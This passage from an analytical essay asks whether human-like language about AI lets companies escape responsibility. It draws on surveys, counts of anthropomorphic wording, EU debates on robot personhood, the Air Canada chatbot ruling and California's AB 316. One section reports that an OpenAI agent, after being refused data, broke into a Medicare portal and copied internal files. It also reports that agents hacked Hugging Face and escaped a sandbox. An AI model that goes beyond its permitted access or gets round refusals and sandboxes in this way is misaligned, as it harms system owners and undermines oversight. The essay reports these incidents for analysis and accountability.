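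Forced choices have the opposite weakness to Hoes and Gilardi's method. They show which message people choose when messages compete, but not whether the rejected message would have influenced someone who saw it alone. Together, the two studies suggest that talk of extinction makes people somewhat more worried about extinction, but that nearer harms still matter more to them. These findings weaken the distraction argument as far as the public is concerned. They would also disappoint the signers, if they hoped that the prospect of being replaced would stir people to act.

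Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian, which people connected with his use of a chatbot, and a lawsuit followed. That news raised interest in regulation far more than either open letter had. The researchers warn that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting political action.

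Their earlier survey, in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, compared with 33% who thought they did. After two years of warnings about what machines might do, many respondents still had an opinion about the companies. The survey cannot show whether that opinion would have been worse without the warnings.

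### What the signers meant

The interview study by Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, is still the fullest evidence about the signers' own views. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signers from MIT. The people who answered lived on five continents and ranged from retired academics to chief executives. All of them read and approved what the students wrote about them, so the quotations are reliable, but the sample is not a reliable guide to the views of signers as a whole.

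The study does not report how many signers feared that machines would replace us. The students say only that a "large majority" did not expect an apocalypse and that "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Their questionnaires asked people to rate how well the letter reflected their own thoughts, but not what they made of "nonhuman minds" or any other phrase. A low rating could therefore have come from dislike of the letter's demands or of its vocabulary.

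James Koppel, a signer who works on software quality, did fear that AI could eradicate humankind, and thought that even a 1% chance of this would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. He said that the letter aimed to get as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground". If so, the question about minds was a strange thing to include, since many signers did not share the fear behind it.

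Several signers explained why they had signed a text they disliked. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought that the letter asked for the wrong thing and that "the reasons were the wrong ones", but he expected the well-known names on it to have an effect on the public. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with nearly every line, told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us". He valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up".

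None of these three singled out the human-like language. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, came closest to DAIR's objection among the signers, but he was talking about products. He thought it was dangerous for chatbots to give people information as if they were human, and he objected to companies presenting ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, worried about being replaced by AI. He said the AI of 2023 was nowhere near human cognition but could still automate much of what creative people do, since in many jobs it only needs to be "good enough".

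Other signers raised the same concerns as the critics. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for online content moderators in poorer countries. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most states. It would be hard to argue that signing the letter distracted either man from present harms.

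The interviews also show a way of excusing companies that does not depend on describing AI as human-like. Phillip Isola of MIT attributed the race between laboratories to competition and "evolutionary forces", and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said that the companies were not interested in destroying the world but did not trust each other to stop. Struckman and Kupiec went much further and blamed Moloch, a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", whom Tegmark had also blamed for the race in an interview. In their account, Moloch makes companies release systems that nobody understands. This gives human traits to competition and presents the companies as its victims. Removing every human-like description of AI from their paper would leave this excuse in place.

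### How common the language is in research papers

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, counted human-like descriptions in the abstracts of more than 200,000 computer science papers from January 2023 to December 2024. They adapted a measure that Cheng had developed with other colleagues in *AnthroScore* (2024). A program takes a sentence such as "The model understands the question", hides the words "the model", and has a language model estimate which pronoun would best fill the gap. The score is

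> log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

where P is the estimated probability. If "he" and "she" together are twice as likely as "it", the score is log 2, which is above zero, and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract if it had at least one such sentence.

By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a second collection, of more than 50,000 abstracts on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The gap between the two collections suggests that the percentages depend heavily on which papers one counts, so the rise within each collection is more informative than the percentages themselves.

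The measure also catches a lot of ordinary technical language. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand" and "hallucinate", but also "train", "prompt" and "achieve". "We trained the model" describes people acting on a system, which is instrument wording, but a pronoun test can count it because people train people too. Some of the rise may therefore come from the growing number of papers about training and prompting language models. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves call terminology an imperfect proxy for how researchers think.

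In the second collection, papers on ethics were among the most anthropomorphic, along with papers on dialogue systems and on how models work internally. This is awkward for critics of the language, because people who study the harms of language technology apparently find it hard to avoid the wording that Bender and Inie warn against.

### How common it is in the news

*AnthroScore* reports that news headlines score higher for human-like language than the abstracts of research papers, even when the comparison includes only papers that news articles cite. Typical verbs in the highest-scoring headlines were "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool".

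For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The average number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month to 842.

Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the situation a sentence describes and the role each thing plays in it. In "artists warn against AI", for example, the situation is a warning and the artists are the speakers. The researchers picked out sentences in which AI had a role that normally belongs to a person, mainly as a thinker or speaker. They found 190 before ChatGPT and 1,011 afterwards, but as a share of all sentences about AI these fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. An ordinary newspaper reader would still have met such language much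 more often, because there were so many more articles about AI.

Part of the fall has a trivial cause, which is that more than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from 2022 news stories about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. After ChatGPT's release, phrases like "AI said" became more common instead.

Two annotators, a computer scientist and a social scientist, also read a sample of the sentences and judged how human-like the language was. They agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The computer scientist tended to see established technical terms where the social scientist saw human traits. A similar difference in training may affect how critics and signers of the 2023 letter read its phrases.

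A table in the study's appendix also covers something close to agent and instrument wording. It gives the number of times AI had each role and that role's share of all the roles AI played.

| Role of AI in the sentence | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Something that people use | 373 (9.1%) | 2,336 (8.2%) |
| Helper | 67 (1.6%) | 455 (1.6%) |
| Creator | 47 (1.1%) | 238 (0.8%) |
| Intentional agent | 45 (1.1%) | 340 (1.2%) |
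| Something that influences events | 23 (0.6%) | 284 (1.0%) |

Journalists described AI more often as something people use than in all four active roles combined. Only the last role changed by a statistically significant amount. The figures cover only the most common roles and include some labelling errors by the software, but they do not suggest that news reports in this period were full of machines acting on their own. Reporters mostly gave ChatGPT, by contrast, roles in a conversation, which is natural for a product that answers questions.

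The share of articles with some language of danger did rise, from 38% to 45%, and words of warning became three times as common as a share of all the language analysed. In a sample of sentences about danger, one annotator found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% before ChatGPT and 64% afterwards, and the other found a similar increase. Much of the increase came from stories about particular uses of AI, such as fraud, but sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. Lazar and colleagues would recognise this last kind of sentence from the extinction statement. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9%.

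### Whether the letters changed anything

None of these counts can show that the open letters changed the language. Ibrahim and Cheng's larger collection begins in January 2023, only two months before the 2023 letter, and they describe a steady rise without any jump. Their other collection ends before the letter appeared. About a third of computer science abstracts already scored as anthropomorphic before the Future of Life Institute wrote about "digital minds", so the institute was using language already common among researchers.

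Ryazanov and colleagues say they cannot establish what caused the changes they found. Their later period includes four months of coverage before the 2023 letter, two months after it, and only the first two days after the extinction statement. Their count might also have missed the phrase "nonhuman minds", because they looked for sentences in which AI thinks or speaks, not for nouns that describe it as a mind.

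They do offer to share their data, so another researcher could split the later period at the end of March 2023 and compare the months before and after. Even a clear jump would be hard to attribute to the letter, because journalists had other reasons to write about dangerous machines that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter, and in early May Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning about AI in interviews.

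## Who is held responsible in laws, courts and official inquiries

Courts, legislatures and regulators, rather than public opinion, decide what a company has to pay for a harm. Since 2017, several of them have had to consider whether a machine could itself be held responsible. Their records should show whether companies have escaped responsibility by blaming their machines.

### Electronic persons in Europe

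Among lawmakers, the European Parliament came closest to holding robots responsible. On 16 February 2017 it asked the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, to analyse a special legal status for robots in the long run. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons, "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament accepted in the same resolution that, for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

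The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, owe money and appear in court. If a robot had the same status, someone it injured could sue it. But the robot would have only the money somebody had set aside for it, so if the manufacturer set aside very little, the victim's claim could be worth nothing.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea. More than 150 experts had signed it by April 2018, and 257 by June. The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical" and complained that it rested on a view of robots "distorted by science fiction" (Euronews, 2018). Critics of the Future of Life Institute made the same charge five years later, and both groups objected to language that made machines sound like people.

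In the letter's full text, translated in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, the signatories reject each existing model of personhood for robots. They argue that a robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, including the right to be paid. Unlike a company, a robot has no people behind it to represent and direct it, and a trust would still need a human trustee. They also call it an error to claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by autonomous robots.

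The translated letter does not contain the argument people often remember it for, that personhood would let manufacturers escape liability. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reported that the experts thought personhood would let manufacturers "off the hook", and Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) attributes the point to Nevejans and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The signatories themselves used this argument to explain why the proposal mattered, and it is sound, since the robot with no money described above would have that effect.

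Mady Delvaux, the member of Parliament responsible for the report, replied that it asked only for a study. Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human* reports that she preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. But the Oxford Martin School quotes a passage, apparently from an earlier draft, which proposed that the more a robot could learn or act autonomously, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". This is the clearest case of lawmakers making the inference that critics fear, that a machine's agency reduces its maker's responsibility. The same passage also favoured strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. The EU has not created electronic persons.

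### The Air Canada chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied in time and got no refund, although an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading.

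In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims decision dated 14 February 2024, Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take the reasonable care it owed Moffatt to give accurate information, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the information it gave. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced ones.

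The case is famous for the airline's defence. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was still just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The words "in effect" mark the phrase about a separate legal entity as the tribunal's paraphrase. According to Rivers, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and did not explain why. That argument would also have excused the airline for mistakes by its human staff, so it did not depend on seeing the chatbot as a mind. A news report later presented the paraphrase as the airline's own words, and the California Senate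 Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reprinted that report as an example of a company trying to blame its AI.

Rivers himself used agent wording when he wrote that the chatbot "suggested" Moffatt could apply later, but he still held the airline responsible. The decision is good evidence that a judge can describe a machine as the speaker without excusing its owner. It is weaker evidence of how a better-argued defence would fare, because an employee represented the airline, which did not explain its main argument, and small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind other courts.

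### California's ban on a defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the act on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington.

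The ban was largely preventive. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the defence theoretical, found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted that it would succeed. The Senate committee knew of no defendant anywhere who had used it successfully. The legislature's research therefore supports the critics' fear only as a possibility. The bill's sponsors thought this justified acting, because they expected courts to take decades to settle the question. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the sponsors, pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace.

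Nobody in the debate argued that a machine should take the blame. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that they understood the aim of stopping defendants from absolving themselves by blaming a machine. They feared that the bill would also stop a company from presenting evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much other parties were at fault. The act as passed preserves those arguments in a clause that is absent from the committees' summaries of the earlier version.

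That clause bars a company from telling a court that the AI did it alone, but the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The Assembly committee noted that victims must often show that the harm was foreseeable, and that an AI system may do something that its owner did not want and that no design choice explains. Fraud and some kinds of discrimination also require intent, which is hard to prove when an AI system carried out the act. These difficulties come from how the systems behave, so a legislature would still face them if it described AI only as an instrument.

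The act's history also counts against a close link between describing AI as an agent and excusing the companies behind it. Its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, claimed in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by her office, that "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". This wording presents AI as the culprit, yet Krell used it to argue for holding companies liable. The Assembly committee retold the story of GPT-4 hiring a TaskRabbit worker and left out the human testers' part in it, but still concluded that AI systems "are not responsible actors".

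### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching Australian public spending on medicines was refused data it had asked for. It then got into an old portal of Services Australia, the country's social services agency, and copied internal files and unpublished statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the statistics were totals without personal information. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

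The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the intrusion to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI noticed it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the government 30 days after that, on 10 September, by emailing a generic address for reports of security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. There also appear to have been delays within the government, based on the emails and text messages used in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

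In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the intrusion should not have happened and that the company should have handled it better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) summarised his evidence as an admission that OpenAI's initial responses "fell short". Kwon described a new alarm that goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said it had let OpenAI warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion, into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar case on Australian sites.

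Kwon did not blame the agent, so far as these reports show. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's copy of a November report, describes the intrusion as having broken no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Albanese, who had earlier called the incident unacceptable, now called it minor. Despite the admission, OpenAI was not expected to face any consequences.

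This is the closest case in the record to a company escaping responsibility for what its machine did, because of a gap in the law. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said criminal law had to account for the actions of AI systems, and that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun treats the AI as an instrument, but the gap exists because the AI did something its owner had not asked for.

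On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its urgent review. It plans a regulator that can evaluate AI models independently and penalise companies. Companies will have to report breaches within a fixed time, and those that report promptly will get some protection from penalties. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent such harm. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had not done enough to stop the intrusion, but not that anyone there intended it.

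According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting; disclosure is currently up to the companies. In September a minister had hoped to introduce bills by the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. By November the government was planning to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the new duties were not yet law.

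An official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. The inquiry's targets are companies, though an investigation is not a finding of fault.

### Who "hacked", who "escaped" and who "failed"

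News outlets described the Medicare intrusion as the act of an AI agent. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) makes the agent the hacker, and iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* does the same with a passive verb. Fortune similarly wrote in headlines that OpenAI's agents "hacked" Hugging Face in July and, after a later lapse, that they "escaped" a sandbox. OpenAI's title for its own account of the Hugging Face attack calls it an "incident", which doesn't imply a culprit.

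| Source | Wording | Who acts | Is the company named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Tech World | "OpenAI agent hacks" | The agent | Yes |
| iTnews | "infiltrated" by an agent | The agent | Yes |
| Fortune, on Hugging Face | "its agents hacked" | The agents | Yes |
| EconoTimes | "OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After" | The company | Yes |
| Information Age, later article | "OpenAI's Medicare breach" | Nobody | Yes, as owner of the breach |
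| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | "incident" | Nobody | Yes |

All six headlines name OpenAI, even where a machine does the hacking. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, readers judged a developer to be a major cause of harm by an autonomous AI system once the story mentioned the developer, so these headlines are unlikely to have hidden OpenAI's role from readers. The 2023 letter's question about "nonhuman minds" named no company. Six headlines are too few to represent the coverage, and a headline about an unnamed "AI" would better illustrate the critics' concern.

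Australian officials attributed the intrusion to the agent and the failure to OpenAI, whose disclosure the government called inadequate. Albanese complained to Altman. OpenAI said the access was unintentional, which is probably true, but a company that wanted to present the event as an accident would say the same thing.

Both the HeadTopics report and Information Age called OpenAI's agents "rogue". A rogue employee is one who acts against orders, and an employer often escapes liability for an employee who acts outside the scope of his job. The Assembly committee in California asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would try the same argument. A company that adopted the word could therefore be preparing a defence, although California's ban on claiming that the AI acted autonomously should block that defence there.

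### What the letter-writers ask for

The letter-writers' demands are in line with California's law. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute listed "liability for AI-caused harm" among the minimum requirements for governing AI, along with new regulators, oversight of the most capable systems and independent auditing. The phrase does not identify who should pay. California's act covers both developers and users, and leaves courts to divide the fault.

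The institute's 2026 *Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes legal personhood for AI systems, as the European signatories had in 2018. Critics had accused the institute of moving responsibility to machines, but it rejects the legal change that would do so most directly.

This position is harder to reconcile with the institute's earlier vocabulary. Campaigners against personhood for AI have good reason to avoid calling it a mind, because if a company really built a nonhuman mind, people would soon ask whether it deserved rights. The European signatories had warned that a robot with the legal status of a human being would acquire rights.

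### Human-like terms in statutes

A statute that describes AI in human terms could cause problems even if lawmakers mean to hold companies responsible. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, objects to laws that say tools "make" consequential decisions. This wording conflates a system's output, such as a score for a job applicant, with the decision by a person or an institution to act on it. People also choose the training data, the passing score and the setting in which to use the system.

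Brookings recommends that legislators use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for what systems do, and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal effects. Instead of writing that AI verifies identity, legislators could specify the contractor using a face-matching program, the developer that trained it, the training data and the threshold for a match. An inspector could then check each of these. Likewise, a purchase order for a system that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the lighting conditions and the acceptable error rate.

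In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, EPIC lawyers Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) call human-like language a convenient tactic for companies that want to distance themselves "both legally and ethically" from harms, including the deaths of some users. They want writers to replace "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs", and legislators to treat chatbots as products whose developers are liable for making them unsafe. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr likewise argues that humanising these systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility.

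Neither Brookings nor EPIC identifies a case that a company won because a statute or a newspaper had used such language. The lawsuits that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji mention, over suicides and homicides linked to chatbots, are against OpenAI and Character.AI, so the plaintiffs knew whom to sue despite the headlines. Brookings expects its remedy to improve outcomes only "at the margin", and it acknowledges that many state laws already name who must test and monitor AI systems.

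The recommendation to name each party is still worth following, because it would help even where nobody is confused about whether machines have minds. If a law puts a duty on whoever makes a decision, the parties can dispute who made it, and a company can win that dispute by playing down its machine's role.

### When people blame the machine

Families of patients who had died are suing UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, in a case filed in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that they say systematically denied care that doctors had approved. According to *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the families allege that UnitedHealth knew the program was wrong 90% of the time and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains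 that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

In its defence, the company describes the program as a tool, while the families say the program denied care. If the families are right about how UnitedHealth used it, "the algorithm denied the claim" is more accurate than "reviewers denied the claim with the help of a guide". A rule that always favoured describing programs as tools would help the company here.

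Killoran and Park instead conclude from the case that dismissing the public's anger at a machine as irrational throws away information about what went wrong. Social scientists have usually treated blaming a computer as scapegoating, in which people shift blame from the powerful to a target that cannot answer back. Killoran and Park accept that this is a danger. They hold that AI systems cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends, and they warn that "autonomous decision-making" can become an excuse.

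They sort such complaints into three kinds:

- **Ignorance.** People say that they do not know how the system works, or that it "just did it". This suggests that its makers or users have explained too little.
- **Diminished control.** People say that they could not overrule the system. This suggests that an institution has given it too much authority, and that someone should restore human oversight.
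- **Condemnation.** People say that the system did something that should never be allowed. This suggests that its design or use breached a shared moral standard, which a technical repair alone may not fix.

An investigator would look for the people responsible for each failure. Killoran and Park match complaints to existing law, under which developers can be liable for defective products, institutions for using them negligently, and users for their own carelessness. If someone complains that "the system wouldn't let me change it", for example, an investigator would ask which manager removed the override.

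Killoran and Park's approach is a proposal. They base their categories on earlier research but do not show that using them has helped any institution investigate a harm better. Their approach also depends on somebody going on to ask about the people or company behind the AI. Blame that stops at the AI can still cost a victim money, as when mock jurors in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues moved the AI's share of the fault to victims and users. In Australia, officials who described an agent as the intruder soon asked when OpenAI had known, and the answer embarrassed the company more than the intrusion had.
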